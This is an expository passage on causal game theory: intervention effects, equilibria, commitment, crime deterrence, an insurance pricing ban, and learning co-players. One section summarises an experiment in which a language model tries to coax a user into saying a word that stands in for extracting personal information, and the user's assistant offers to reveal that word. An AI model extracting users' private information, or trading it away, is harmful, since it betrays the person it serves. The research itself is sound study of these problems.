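In the job-market example, a job is worth 5 to the worker, university costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2, and the firm gains 3 from a hard worker and loses 2 on a lazy one. The firm also loses 1 if its system rejects a hard worker. Half of all workers are hard-working, and the game has three kinds of equilibrium:

- **Nobody goes to university.** The system hires all non-graduates, and could hire graduates with any probability.
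- **Half of the hard workers go.** The system hires all graduates and four fifths of non-graduates.
- **Everybody goes.** The system hires all graduates, and non-graduates with a probability of at most 3/5. At any higher probability, lazy workers would stay away.

The table compares two changes: forcing every worker to go, and sending each worker with probability one half. For each change, it gives the worker's expected payoff by the agents' original equilibrium and by whether the firm knows of the change before its system chooses a policy.

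| | Nobody went | Half of hard workers went | Everybody went |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Forced, unannounced | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Forced, announced | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Lottery, unannounced | 1.75 to 4.25 | 3.75 | 1.75 to 3.25 |
| Lottery, announced | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Hammond and colleagues report −3/2 and 7/2 for unannounced compulsory attendance and 17/4 for the announced lottery. The remaining figures follow from the same payoffs. The value of announcing a change is the difference between the results for its announced and unannounced versions. Comparing the published figures with each other would overstate that value, because the lottery also spares half of all workers the cost of university.

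The −3/2 arises in the equilibrium where nobody goes. The system never meets a graduate there, so rejecting all graduates does not lower the firm's payoff, and the policy can persist. If an outsider then forces the worker to go, the worker loses an average of 1.5 getting a degree and does not get the job. If the system hires graduates with probability q, the worker's expected payoff is 5q − 1.5, which can be anything from −3/2 to 7/2. More generally, unannounced changes can put co-players in situations that never arose before, where the assumption that everyone was playing a best response is little help in predicting what they will do.

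If the firm knows about the lottery, its system hires everybody, so the worker's expected payoff is 4.25 in all three columns. The effect still varies because the starting points differ. It is −0.75 if nobody went before, +0.25 if half of the hard workers went, and +0.75 if everybody did. As Smithline notes, a causal question about a game naturally has a set of answers, one for each equilibrium, unless the analyst has a reason to choose among them.

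The announcement never hurts the worker in this table, but that depends on the share of hard workers. If that share were below one third, a system that learned nothing from degrees would reject everyone. The worker would then pay for university half the time and never get the job.

The lottery also shows why installing a policy is different from observing one. Observing the worker's policy lets the analyst rule out equilibria in which the worker behaves differently. The worker doesn't attend at random in any equilibrium of the original game, so treating the lottery as an observation rules out every equilibrium and leaves no answer.

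### Which co-players can have a reason to adapt

With many agents, solving the whole game again may be slow, and most of the agents may have no reason to change. The analyst can often identify them from the diagram alone. A mechanism is relevant to an agent's policy if changing that mechanism, and nothing else, can change which policies the agent might choose. If the analyst keeps only the mechanisms and draws an arrow wherever one is relevant to a policy, the result is a relevance graph. For the job market with best responses, it contains these arrows:

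| Mechanism | Relevant to the worker's policy? | Relevant to the hiring policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hard workers | Yes | Yes |
| Worker's payoffs | Yes | No |
| Firm's payoffs | No | Yes |
| Worker's policy | – | Yes |
| Hiring policy | Yes | – |

An agent can have a reason to adapt even when no arrow leads directly from the change to its policy. A tax on hiring lazy workers alters the firm's payoffs, which are not relevant to the worker's policy but are relevant to the hiring policy, which is in turn relevant to the worker's. The analyst should therefore follow the arrows from whatever changed, and can hold fixed any policy that no chain of arrows reaches.

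Hammond and colleagues prove a test for finding the arrows. For best responses, a mechanism is relevant to a policy if it meets either of two conditions:

- it could still tell the agent something about the payoffs that depend on the decision, once the agent knows what it observes and what it does;
- it affects what the agent observes in the first place.

The analyst checks each condition by tracing paths through the diagram. Knowing a variable's value normally blocks any path through it. But if two arrows on the path both point to the variable, the path is open only if the agent knows the value of that variable or of something it causes. In the job market, arrows from the worker's policy and from temperament both point to education. The hiring system observes education, so the path from the worker's policy through education and temperament to the firm's payoff is open. What a degree indicates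 about a worker's temperament therefore depends on which workers choose to get one.

In the workshop, a path runs from A's policy through A's speed and the defect to B's cost. B sees only the mark, so the path is open and B can have a reason to adapt. If B could also see how fast A made each part, the path would be blocked. B could then use one policy whatever A did, inspecting every part made fast, but carefully made parts only if they were marked. A's switch would reduce shipped defects by 0.02 whether or not anyone told B about it, so the fixed-policy and re-optimised effects would be equal.

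This equality requires B to have a sensible rule for fast parts even if A has never made one. A best response need not include such a rule, because B loses nothing by having a bad policy for a situation that never arises. The second condition covers this possibility, so an arrow remains from A's policy to B's under plain best responses. The arrow disappears under Koller and Milch's strategic relevance, an older and stricter notion that uses only the first condition and assumes that agents would act sensibly in every situation. The same reasoning explains Hammond and colleagues' table entry for the share of hard workers. Workers know their own temperament, so the share matters to their policy only if one temperament never occurs.

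A missing arrow guarantees that the agent has no reason to adapt, whatever the probabilities and payoffs, but an arrow shows only that some probabilities and payoffs could give it a reason. For example, B has an arrow from A's policy, yet B keeps its old policy if A's defect rate rises from 10% to 40%.

Interventions can add or remove arrows. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) shows that forcing the worker to attend university makes the worker's policy irrelevant to the hiring policy, because temperament no longer influences education. Hiding the worker's education from the hiring system has the same side effect. With the payoffs above, the system would then hire everybody, and no worker would have a reason to go to university. Mishra and colleagues suggest measuring how robust a dependency is by the smallest number of variables one must intervene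 on to break it.

### Replaying a single case with new policies

To answer a question about one particular case, the analyst follows Pearl's three steps but, after making the change, also recomputes any policies that respond to it. The workshop calculation was easy because B's new policy is to inspect everything. Harder cases involve two complications.

One is randomness in the policies themselves. Suppose B inspected 90% of marked parts but skipped this one, and would have inspected 95% under a new policy. How likely is it that B would also have skipped this part under the new policy? Hammond and colleagues assume that an agent's random choices under one policy are independent of its choices under another, so the probability is 5%. If B instead used the same random number under both policies and skipped the parts with the highest numbers, the probability would be 50%. Knowing that B plays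 a best response does not help to decide between these assumptions, because both are consistent with the same policies.

The other complication is how much we can infer from the actual case about policies in the imagined one. Hammond and colleagues mostly use what they call the simplicity principle, under which every policy can be recalculated after a pre-policy intervention. Their alternative keeps any policy that the change cannot affect, which retains more of the evidence. If a supplier chose between two equally profitable materials before A started work, and we know from the records which one it chose, there is little reason to reopen that choice when asking about A's speed. The simplicity principle is easier to apply, but it would discard this information.

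### Changes that only some agents know about

An announcement does not always reach everyone. Suppose a second inspector, C, has the same costs and policy as B and handles half of the parts. If only B hears about A's switch, none of B's parts ship defective, but 10% of C's do. The overall defect rate is 5%, so the effect is +0.03, which is between the +0.08 when neither inspector hears about the switch and the −0.02 when both do.

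That case requires only an average, because neither inspector's best policy depends on the other's. Mishra and colleagues give a method for any pattern of which agents know about which changes. The analyst puts the changes in a sequence and groups the agents by the version of the game they know. After solving one version, the analyst fixes the policies of the agents who will not learn of any later changes, makes the next change, and solves again for the rest. The analyst can also undo a change between stages, so that one agent knows about it and a later one does not. The method includes as special cases fully post-policy interventions, which no agents know about, and fully pre-policy interventions, which all agents know about. The computation is generally intractable for large games, and Mishra and colleagues demonstrate the method only on small examples.

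The analyst can model false announcements by undoing a change. If somebody tells B that A is fast when A is still careful, B inspects everything, and shipped defects fall by 0.02, as they would if the announcement were true. B needlessly pays 0.15 per part instead of 0.059.

In Mishra and colleagues' main example, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, each serve one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one cooperates, that prisoner serves five years and the other goes free. Both defect in equilibrium, for a total of four years. Suppose Alice, but not Bob, hears that both will go free if they both cooperate. Alice now believes she is in a game where mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium. If she cooperates or defects with equal probability while Bob defects, the expected total is half of five plus half of four, or 4.5 years. The offer raises the expected total even if it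 is a lie, because the two never both cooperate.

The example depends heavily on how Alice chooses. Even with the reward, cooperating never leaves her better off than defecting. If Bob cooperates, she goes free either way, and if he defects, cooperating adds three years to her sentence. Alice would therefore defect if she were cautious or realised that Bob had not heard the offer, and the total would stay at four years. The example shows that a partly visible reward can backfire, but not that this is likely.

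### Commitment

An agent can sometimes gain by committing to a policy and letting others know. Mishra and colleagues treat this as an intervention on the policy of one agent, the leader. The other agent, the follower, can see the intervention. In their example, the leader chooses top or bottom and the follower chooses left or right. The table shows the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower: left | Follower: right |
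|---|---|---|
| Leader: top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader: bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower's best response to top is left, so the only equilibrium gives the leader 2. If the leader publicly commits to bottom, the follower switches to right, and the leader gets 3. The follower also does better, getting 2 instead of 1.

If the leader commits to bottom in secret, the follower still plays left and the leader gets 1. Mishra and colleagues state a payoff of 2 for this case, but their payoff table gives 1. Switching to bottom therefore changes the leader's payoff by +1 if the follower knows about it and by −1 if not. A fixed-policy analysis would make every commitment to bottom look like a mistake because it leaves out the follower's response, which the commitment is meant to produce.

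The leader can do better still by committing to a random policy. If the leader plays top half the time, right is still the follower's best response, and the leader's expected payoff is 3.5. Mishra and colleagues calculate that the best commitment is to play top two thirds of the time, for a payoff of 11/3 (about 3.67). At exactly two thirds the follower is indifferent, so the leader gets this payoff only if the follower still chooses right. Playing top slightly less often makes right strictly better for the follower and gives the leader almost the same payoff.

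### Experiments with AI agents

In *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) use announced policies to steer AI agents towards outcomes that a person wants. They call such a policy a pre-policy and define its effect as the probability of the desired outcome in the altered game minus its probability in the original game. When a game has several equilibria, this definition requires a probability for each equilibrium.

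In one example, a household robot can cook or help a person take out the trash, and the person can do the job with the robot or get outside help. In one equilibrium, they work together and each gets a payoff of 2. In the other, the robot cooks, the person gets outside help, and each gets 1. If both equilibria were equally likely beforehand, a robot known to always help with the trash would raise the probability of collaboration from 0.5 to 1, an effect of +0.5.

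To find a good pre-policy, Liu and colleagues propose trying one out, letting the other agents settle on best responses, estimating the probability of the desired outcome, and adjusting the pre-policy to increase it. They acknowledge that this probability may jump after a small change in the pre-policy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who plays rock slightly less than a third of the time gives the opponent a reason never to play paper. Such jumps could mislead a search that moves in small steps. In the workshop, a search for the defect rate that minimises shipped defects would start at 10%. Each small increase from there would raise the number shipped, so the search would never reach the rates above 41%, where B inspects everything.

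Liu and colleagues' first experiment uses a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares. A blue agent, which stands in for a human, tries to reach a green square in as few steps as possible, and two other agents can act as barriers. When one of them blocks the way to the bottom-right corner, the blue agent's best response is to go to the green square at the top right instead. They present this as an illustration and report no scores.

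In the second experiment, two copies of the language model GPT-4 bargain over an object that costs the seller 40 ZUP, a made-up currency. Without a pre-policy, they agreed on an average price of about 46. The pre-policy had the buyer name a fixed price and ignore all counteroffers. A language model reviewed each negotiation and recommended raising or lowering the next fixed price by 1 or 3 ZUP. Over five runs, prices ended close to 40, about 6 lower than without the pre-policy. In one exchange, the seller accepted 42 after noting the buyer's position.

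Accepting any price above 40 is the seller's best response to a buyer who will not move, so the result matches what re-optimisation would predict. However, the seller responded to the buyer's messages with the same underlying model as before, so one could equally describe the reduction as a fixed-policy effect in which the seller observes the buyer's firmness. The experiment also has no condition in which the buyer commits to a price without the seller knowing, so it cannot show how much of the reduction comes from the seller's knowledge of the commitment.

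In the third experiment, a language model answers a user's questions while trying to get the user to say "banana", a stand-in for extracting personal information. The pre-policy is a message from the user's own AI assistant, offering to say the word if the model answers well and directly. Liu and colleagues compared a message written by a person with one that a language model had developed through trial and error. GPT-4 scored how informative the answers were. The table shows the average scores over ten runs.

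| Subject | No pre-policy | Written by a person | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.00 | 8.10 | 7.10 |
| Cooking | 6.80 | 8.20 | 6.80 |
| Fitness | 1.00 | 7.40 | 7.60 |
| Pet care | 7.60 | 7.00 | 7.70 |

The average score rises from 4.1 without a pre-policy to 7.3 with the learned one. The human-written message averages about 7.7 across the four subjects, although Liu and colleagues print 7.42. Almost all of the learned message's gain comes from science and fitness, where the answers without a pre-policy scored 1. It made almost no difference in cooking and pet care, where the answers were already informative. The scores measure only the quality of the answers, so they provide no evidence that the assistant protected the user's information. In its message, the assistant offers to reveal the word it was supposed to protect.

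## Equilibrium shifts and questions with more than one answer

So far only B has had anything to gain or lose in the workshop. Once A has payoffs too, each agent's best policy depends on the other's. A change to one agent's incentives can then alter the other agent's behaviour while leaving the first agent's unchanged.

### A worker who responds to fines

Suppose careful work costs A 0.35 per part in time and effort, and A pays a fine of 1 for each defect that B finds. No pair of fixed choices is stable:

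- If A is careful, B inspects only the marked parts. Working fast would raise the share of parts on which B finds a defect from 8% to 40%. That adds 0.32 in fines and saves 0.35 in effort, so A switches to fast.
- If A is fast, B inspects everything. Careful work would cut the share of defects found from 50% to 10%. That saves 0.40 in fines for 0.35 in effort, so A switches to careful.

The only equilibrium is mixed. Both agents randomise, and each one's mixture leaves the other indifferent. B still inspects every marked part, because at least 31% of marked parts are defective whatever A does. Let r be the share of unmarked parts that B inspects and d the share of all parts that are defective.

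B finds a fraction 0.80 + 0.20r of all defects, and fast work produces 0.40 more defects per part than careful work. A is indifferent if the additional fines equal the effort saved:

- 0.40 × (0.80 + 0.20r) = 0.35, so r = 3/8

B is indifferent about unmarked parts if their chance of a defect equals the inspection cost of 0.15:

- 0.20d / (0.20d + 0.80(1 − d)) = 0.15, so d = 12/29, or about 41%

A must work fast on 91/116 of the parts, or about 78%, to produce that many defects. A fifth of the defects have no mark and B misses 5/8 of those, so 12/29 × 1/5 × 5/8 = 3/58 of all parts, or 5.2%, ship defective.

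Now raise the fine to 1.05. The effect depends on who responds.

| Who adapts to the higher fine | Parts A makes fast | Unmarked parts B inspects | Parts shipped defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78% | 3/8 | 5.2% |
| Only A | 0% | 3/8 | 1.25% |
| Both | 78% | 1/6 | 6.9% |

If B keeps its policy, fast work costs A an additional 0.3675 in fines, more than the 0.35 it saves. A becomes careful, and the rate of shipped defects falls by 3.9 percentage points. But B would inspect fewer unmarked parts if A were careful. In the new equilibrium, A's additional fines from fast work must again equal 0.35, which happens when B inspects only 1/6 of the unmarked parts. A's speed has to stay the same because it keeps B indifferent, and the higher fine doesn't change B's costs. The rate of shipped defects therefore rises to 2/29, or 6.9%, 1.7 points higher than before.

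This affects only the customers. In both equilibria, B pays an average of 0.15 per part, and A's effort and fines come to 0.4375.

The result holds only for a limited range of fines:

| Fine per defect found | A's policy | B's policy | Parts shipped defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.875 | Always fast | Inspect everything | 0% |
| Between 0.875 and 1.094 | Fast on 78% of parts | Inspect marked parts and some unmarked ones | Rises from 0% to 8.3% |
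| Above 1.094 | Always careful | Inspect marked parts | 2% |

An analyst who tried fines of 1 and 1.05 and extended the trend would badly misjudge the effect of a fine of 1.10. At that level, the inspections of marked parts are enough to deter A, and the rate drops to 2%.

### Tsebelis on penalties and crime

The argument behind this example comes from a political science paper, *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989), which criticised economists for treating a driver's chance of meeting the police like the chance of rain. The police have less reason to patrol if nobody speeds, whereas rain does not depend on what people do. Tsebelis called the mistake of treating a rational opponent as part of nature the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed he was alone on his island until he found a footprint.

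In his model, a driver chooses whether to speed and the police choose whether to enforce the limit. Drivers prefer to speed only if the police are absent, and the police prefer to enforce only if drivers speed. As in the workshop, the only equilibrium is mixed. In words instead of his symbols:

- share of drivers who speed = W / (G + W), where G is what the police gain by enforcing the limit against a speeding driver, and W is what they waste by enforcing it against a law-abiding one
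- share of the time the police enforce = T / (T + L), where T is what a driver gains by speeding when the police are absent, and L is what the driver loses by speeding when they are present

A higher penalty increases L, which appears only in the formula for enforcement, so it reduces enforcement and leaves speeding unchanged. Tsebelis derives the same result for rewarding people who obey the law, and extends the argument to regulated firms, economic sanctions and managers monitoring their subordinates. He concludes that reducing violations requires changing the monitor's payoffs. This also holds in the workshop example. If an inspection cost B 0.10 instead of 0.15, with the fine still at its original value of 1, A would work fast on only 52% of parts, and 3.8% of parts would ship defective instead of 5.2%.

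The workshop differs from his model because B inspects marked parts even when A is careful, so a fine above 1.094 is enough to deter carelessness. His police stop enforcing altogether when nobody speeds, so no penalty is large enough to deter speeding on its own.

Tsebelis accepts that a higher penalty would probably reduce violations in the short run, until the police notice and cut back enforcement. He also argues that the equilibrium doesn't require too much of the players, because it still holds if they are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs or merely switch to whatever has been working better. The second claim is about learning and needs its own test. For evidence, he cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that research had not established a deterrent effect of penalties. This is weak support, because the evidence could have been just as unclear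 if penalties did deter violations but the effect was hard to measure.

His critics replied the following year in an exchange titled *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990). Bianco objects that the game should be repeated instead of played once. The subtitle also questions the number of players.

Repetition changes the outcome in the workshop. Suppose A makes a large batch every day, so B can tell by evening from the share of marked parts how fast A worked. B inspects only marked parts as long as A has always been careful, but if A is ever fast, both play the mixed equilibrium from then on. Working fast for a day saves A 0.03 per part, but afterwards A pays 0.4375 per part instead of 0.43. A therefore stays careful if each day matters to A at least 80% as much as the day before. The same condition applies at a fine of 1.05, so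 2% of parts ship defective at either fine.

The number of players matters too. If B inspected the parts of a thousand workers without knowing who made which, a higher fine for one worker would make that worker careful and leave B's policy unchanged. The fixed-policy calculation would then be right about that worker's parts, but wrong if the higher fine applied to everybody. Tsebelis anticipates part of this objection. He notes that the police do not respond to any individual driver, but argues that the same equilibrium results when each driver picks the more profitable option.

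He is less convincing when he extends the result to police who plan ahead while the public only reacts. He argues that police who had deterred all speeding would then want to patrol less, but this is true only if they cannot commit to a level of patrolling. If B could publicly commit to inspecting slightly more than 3/8 of unmarked parts, A would always be careful, only 1.25% of parts would ship defective, and B's cost would fall from 0.15 to about 0.093. Even so, a higher fine would not improve quality. At 1.05, B would need to commit to inspecting only 1/6 of unmarked parts, and the share of parts shipped defective would rise to about 1.7%.

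### Reporting an effect with several values

The repeated workshop has at least two equilibria at each fine. In the cooperative one, 2% of parts ship defective. If A and B simply play the mixed equilibrium every day, the rate is 5.2% at the lower fine and 6.9% at the higher one. Knowing that both agents play best responses does not tell the analyst which equilibrium they are in. There are four possible answers to what the higher fine does:

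| | Cooperative after | Mixed after |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative before | 0 | +4.9 points |
| Mixed before | −3.2 points | +1.7 points |

There are several ways to report such a set of answers, and they differ in how much the analyst has to assume.

Bounds require the fewest assumptions. Here the effect lies between −3.2 and +4.9 points if only these equilibria are considered, though repeated games usually have many more. If the analyst assumes that the agents remain in the same kind of equilibrium, the range shrinks to between 0 and +1.7, which is enough to conclude that the fine does not help.

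A statement that is true in every equilibrium can be more useful than a wide range. Hammond and colleagues ask, for example, whether setting a variable to some value would raise an agent's expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium. The analyst can also ask whether it does so in at least one equilibrium, which is enough to show that a risk exists. In the workshop example, at least 2% of parts ship defective in both equilibria at both fines, so a regulator with a target of 1% would know that neither fine meets it.

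A selection rule picks out some equilibria as more plausible. A and B are both better off in the cooperative equilibrium than in the mixed one, and an analyst who expects them to reach it would report an effect of 0. The analyst also has to justify the rule, because two agents who distrust each other may never reach the equilibrium they both prefer.

Finally, the analyst can assign a probability to each equilibrium and report an average. With equal probabilities, the expected rate goes from 3.6% to 4.4%, an effect of +0.9 points before rounding. This figure depends as much on the probabilities as on the game. Tsebelis suggests that better probabilities might come from a common signal, if the players use one to coordinate, because the frequency of the signal gives the frequency of each equilibrium. Without data on such a signal, equal probabilities are a convention, and it would be sensible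 to publish the full range next to the average.

### Policies that carry over after an observation

If the records show that 2% of parts shipped defective last month, A and B were not playing the mixed equilibrium. It is harder to decide how much we can infer from this about an imagined month in which something was different.

The difficulty arises only with pre-policy interventions, since agents keep their actual policies after a post-policy one.

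The supplier from the previous section earns the same from two materials, and an outsider again sets A's speed. Careful work spoils 10% of parts with either material. Fast work spoils 50% with the standard material and 30% with a tougher one. The records show that A was careful, the supplier sent the tougher material, and 2% of parts shipped defective. What would that rate have been if everyone had known in advance that A would work fast?

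With the tougher material, B would still inspect only marked parts, since 30% is below the 41% at which B's best response changes. The rate would be 6%, an effect of +4 points. With the standard material, B would inspect everything and the rate would be 0, an effect of −2 points.

Under the simplicity principle, the analyst recalculates every policy, including the supplier's. Either material would have been a best response, so the answer is the set of both effects, and even the sign is uncertain. Under the alternative, which Hammond and colleagues call the closest-possible-world principle, the analyst keeps the supplier's choice because A's speed does not affect the supplier's earnings, and the only answer is +4.

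The closest-possible-world principle takes more work. To find out which policies to keep, the analyst has to trace the change through policies that may depend on each other in loops and agents who may be indifferent between several choices, but there may then be less of the game to solve again. The principle also relies more heavily on the diagram. If the supplier did care about A's speed and the analyst had left out that arrow, the answer of +4 would be wrong, but the wider set might still contain the right answer.

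Hammond and colleagues give an algorithm for this tracing, although both principles lead to the same answers in their job-market questions. Neither principle settles every case. In the repeated workshop, a higher fine changes A's payoffs, which can change A's policy and, through it, B's, so last month's 2% is not enough to establish that A and B would have cooperated under the higher fine. An analyst who believes that habits persist has to add that assumption as a selection rule.

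### A pricing ban in the home insurance market

Hammond and colleagues apply their method to a proposal by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator. Home insurers attracted new customers with low prices and charged them more at renewal, so people who never switched paid the most. The FCA proposed to ban insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. It expected fewer people to switch, prices to rise for switchers and fall for those who renewed, and customers to be better off on average.

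The model has two insurers and one customer, who already has a policy with one of them. Most of its figures come from data on the UK market between 2013 and 2018:

- A policy costs an insurer £206 to provide and is worth £296 to the customer.
- 72% of customers are savvy and will switch if it saves them more than £38, the cost of switching. The other 28% never switch.
- The first insurer starts with 60% of the customers, a figure that Hammond and colleagues chose for the illustration.

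The insurers know about the ban before they set their pricing algorithms, so the ban is a pre-policy intervention. In the diagram, it removes the arrows from the customer's current insurer to the prices. To select among equilibria, Hammond and colleagues keep only those that involve no randomisation and are trembling-hand perfect, meaning they would survive if every agent occasionally made a small mistake. The customer's benefit in the table is the value of the insurance policy minus its price and any switching cost.

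| | No ban | Ban | Ban, and switching is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for new customers | £206 | £288 or £250, depending on the insurer | £224 |
| Price for renewing customers | £244 | £288 or £250, depending on the insurer | £224 |
| Customer's average benefit | £52 | About £23 | £72 |

The ban makes customers worse off by about £29 on average. Switchers pay more, as the FCA expected, but so do customers who renew. With a single price, an insurer can attract a rival's customers only by also charging its own inert customers less, and Hammond and colleagues find that this is not profitable. If the regulator also made switching free, customers would be £20 better off than without the ban.

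The customer's average benefit is the same in every equilibrium Hammond and colleagues find, so the welfare result does not depend on which one the market is in, but the amount of switching does. Savvy customers are indifferent between staying and leaving at these prices. Without the ban, the share who switch could be 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72%. With the ban, it could be 0% or 43.2%. Hammond and colleagues weight the outcomes equally, which gives averages of 36% and 21.6%, and conclude that the ban reduces switching by 14.4 points. But the possible changes range from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 43.2, so their confirmation of the FCA's first prediction depends on the equal weights.

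The prices also seem doubtful. At £288 and £250, savvy customers of the more expensive insurer are indifferent about switching. If they stay, the cheaper insurer could cut its price to £249, win them and roughly double its profit. If they leave, the more expensive insurer could cut its price to £287, keep them and more than triple its profit. Either way, one insurer is not playing a best response, at least if they set prices simultaneously, as the model assumes. The £224 price has the same problem, as do the outcomes without the ban in which savvy customers switch. Hammond and colleagues present the model as highly simplified, and it is best read as a demonstration of how to pose the regulator's questions, not as evidence about the ban.

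### Hidden causes that agents can sense

All of these calculations assume that the randomness in an agent's choices is unrelated to the randomness in the outcomes. This assumption fails if an agent senses something the analyst cannot see. Suppose half of A's material is good and half is brittle. Careful work spoils 10% of parts with either kind, while fast work spoils 10% with good material and 90% with brittle. An experiment that set A's speed at random would give the usual defect rates of 10% for careful work and 50% for fast work.

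But suppose A always guesses correctly whether the material is good or brittle. A then does best to work fast on good material and carefully on brittle material, which leaves only 10% of parts defective. B inspects the marked parts, and 2% of parts ship defective. Neither agent randomises, and raising the fine from 1 to 1.05 changes nothing. The experiment could not have distinguished this workshop from the original one, where the same increase adds 1.7 points.

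In *Learning in Causal Markov Games* (2026), Maiti and Bareinboim build a general model of such situations. It extends the Markov game, a multi-agent Markov decision process in which each agent has its own rewards. In their version, a hidden factor can influence an agent's natural action (what it would do if it followed its intuition), everyone's rewards and the next state. An agent's policy can take this intuition as an input and either follow or override it. The hidden factors are independent across agents, so once the state is known, one agent's intuition gives no information about another's. This restriction excludes cases such as two investors who react to the same rumour.

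Maiti and Bareinboim illustrate the model with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which hidden circumstances, such as the strength of the evidence, affect both the prisoners' intuitions and their payoffs. If the prisoners ignore their intuitions, constant defection is an equilibrium that gives each of them −1.9 per round. In one environment, their intuitions are right, and following them gives each prisoner 0. In another, their intuitions are wrong, so following them gives −2.4 and doing the opposite gives 0. Experiments that set the prisoners' actions would give identical results in both environments. They prove that any Markov game in which some agent has a choice of actions corresponds to at least two such environments, one where natural play is worse than the ordinary equilibrium and one where it is better. The difference can be arbitrarily large.

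The equilibria they compute are approximate causal Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount by changing how it acts on the state and its own intuition. They offer two algorithms:

- One requires the learner to see every agent's intuition after each step. It comes with a guarantee for a finite amount of data, but the amount can be large. For two agents with two actions each, the bound is about 16 times the one for an ordinary Markov game.
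- The other works for two agents when neither ever sees the other's intuition. Both act at random for a while, and the algorithm infers the hidden intuitions from patterns in the rewards and in what happens next. This works only if different intuitions leave distinguishable traces, and the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data.

In a test of the algorithm for unseen intuitions, an agent trained on 100,000 random rounds of the prisoner's dilemma played 10,000 rounds against each of two standard opponents, one that copied its last move and one that always defected. The trained agent's total stayed near zero, while the copying opponent lost about 35,000 and the defecting one lost about 23,000. Neither opponent adapted its policy, so the test measures how well the trained agent exploits fixed policies, not what would happen if both agents used their intuitions.

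Both algorithms return a single equilibrium even if the game has several. An analyst who ran either before and after a change would get one number for the effect and no indication of how many others were possible.

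## Measuring influence on co-players that are still learning

An equilibrium calculation finds policies that agents might eventually settle on, but not how long they take to settle or what happens in the meantime. Some agents never settle. If B needs months to notice that A is working fast, a manager cannot use either B's old policy or B's best response to predict how many defective parts the workshop will ship this year.

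The learning-path effect, which holds fixed only the co-players' learning rule, covers this case.

### Replaying the learning process

To calculate the effect, the analyst runs the same learning process with and without the change:

1. Save the state of every learner just before the change. This includes its policy and anything else that affects its later updates, such as running estimates, stored experience and the settings of its learning algorithm.
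2. Make two copies and apply the change to one of them.
3. Run both copies forward from the same random seed (the number from which a computer generates its random draws), so that both have the same luck.
4. At each date, subtract the outcome of the unchanged run from the outcome of the changed one.
5. Repeat the pair of runs with many seeds.

If Y(t) is the outcome at date t, this gives two figures:

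- effect at date t = Y(t) with the change − Y(t) without it
- total effect up to horizon T = the sum of the effects at dates 1 to T

The analyst should report both, because they can have opposite signs.

Two runs that share a seed can still end up using different random numbers. If each run draws all its random numbers from one stream, one extra draw in either run shifts every later draw in that run. Giving each part of the run and each decision its own stream avoids this.

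The analyst also has to state whether the agent under study keeps learning, because this changes the effects. A might keep working fast whatever happens, or return to careful work if B finds too many defects.

A third run is used to measure how much of the effect comes through the co-players' learning. The analyst makes the change but gives the co-players the policies they had at each date in the unchanged run. Subtracting the effect in this run from the full effect leaves the part due to how the change altered the co-players' learning. Freezing their policies at the starting date instead would be wrong, because they might have kept learning without the change.

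### How long the inspector takes to react

In the version of the workshop without fines, suppose A switches permanently to fast and the parts come in batches. B's estimate of the defect rate starts at 0.10. After each batch, B learns the true rate and moves its estimate 10% of the way towards it. B always uses the policy that would be cheapest if the estimate were right, so B starts inspecting unmarked parts once the estimate passes 12/29, or about 0.414.

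After n fast batches, the estimate is:

- estimate = 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ

This is 0.408 after 14 batches and 0.418 after 15. B therefore inspects only marked parts in the first 15 batches and every part from the 16th onwards. In each of the first 15 batches, 10% of parts ship defective instead of 2%, and after that none do.

| Batch | Effect in that batch | Total effect so far | Average per batch so far |
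|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.08 | +0.40 | +0.08 |
| 15 | +0.08 | +1.20 | +0.08 |
| 30 | −0.02 | +0.90 | +0.03 |
| 75 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | −0.02 | −1.50 | −0.01 |

The first 15 batches add 15 × 0.08 = 1.2. At 0.02 per batch, another 60 batches cancel this, so the total reaches zero at batch 75. If each batch has 1,000 parts, the workshop ships 1,200 extra defective parts before B reacts.

The fixed-policy effect (+0.08) is exact for each of the first 15 batches and the re-optimised effect (−0.02) is exact for each later one, but neither gives the total effect. Over an unlimited period, even the sign of the total depends on how much weight the analyst gives to later batches. The total is positive if each batch counts 98% as much as the one before, and negative if each counts 99% as much.

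The result also depends on how fast B learns:

| How far the estimate moves per batch | Batches before B reacts | Batch at which the total reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the way | 30 | 150 |
| 10% | 15 | 75 |
| 20% | 7 | 35 |
| 50% | 3 | 15 |

How quickly B reacts also depends on the size of the change. If A's new way of working spoiled 42% of parts instead of 50%, the re-optimised effect would still be −0.02, but B would need 38 batches to react because the estimate would only just pass the threshold.

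Influence through learning can outlast the change that caused it, though here only by one batch. If A returned to careful work after batch 15, B would still inspect everything in batch 16. The estimate would then fall to 0.386, and B would go back to inspecting only marked parts. The total effect would be +1.18, because the workshop would have taken nearly all the losses involved in teaching B and then given up the benefit.

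The calculation so far needs no random seeds, because nothing in it is random. If each batch had only 20 parts and B saw only how many were defective, the estimate near the threshold would have a standard deviation of about 0.025. The estimate rises there by only about 0.009 per batch, so chance alone could easily make B react two or three batches earlier or later.

### When the worker responds to the inspector's learning

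The fine of 1 per defect found and A's cost of 0.35 per part for careful work apply again. B learns as before. Suppose A can see which parts B currently inspects and always picks the cheaper speed for the next batch.

A works fast for 15 batches, until B starts inspecting everything. A then works carefully, and after one batch B's estimate has fallen enough that B goes back to inspecting only marked parts. From then on, A alternates three fast batches with one careful one.

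A does better by considering what B learns from each batch. If A works carefully in every third batch, B's estimate never goes above 0.381, and B never inspects an unmarked part. A careful batch costs A 0.03 more per part than a fast one, but it avoids batches in which B inspects everything.

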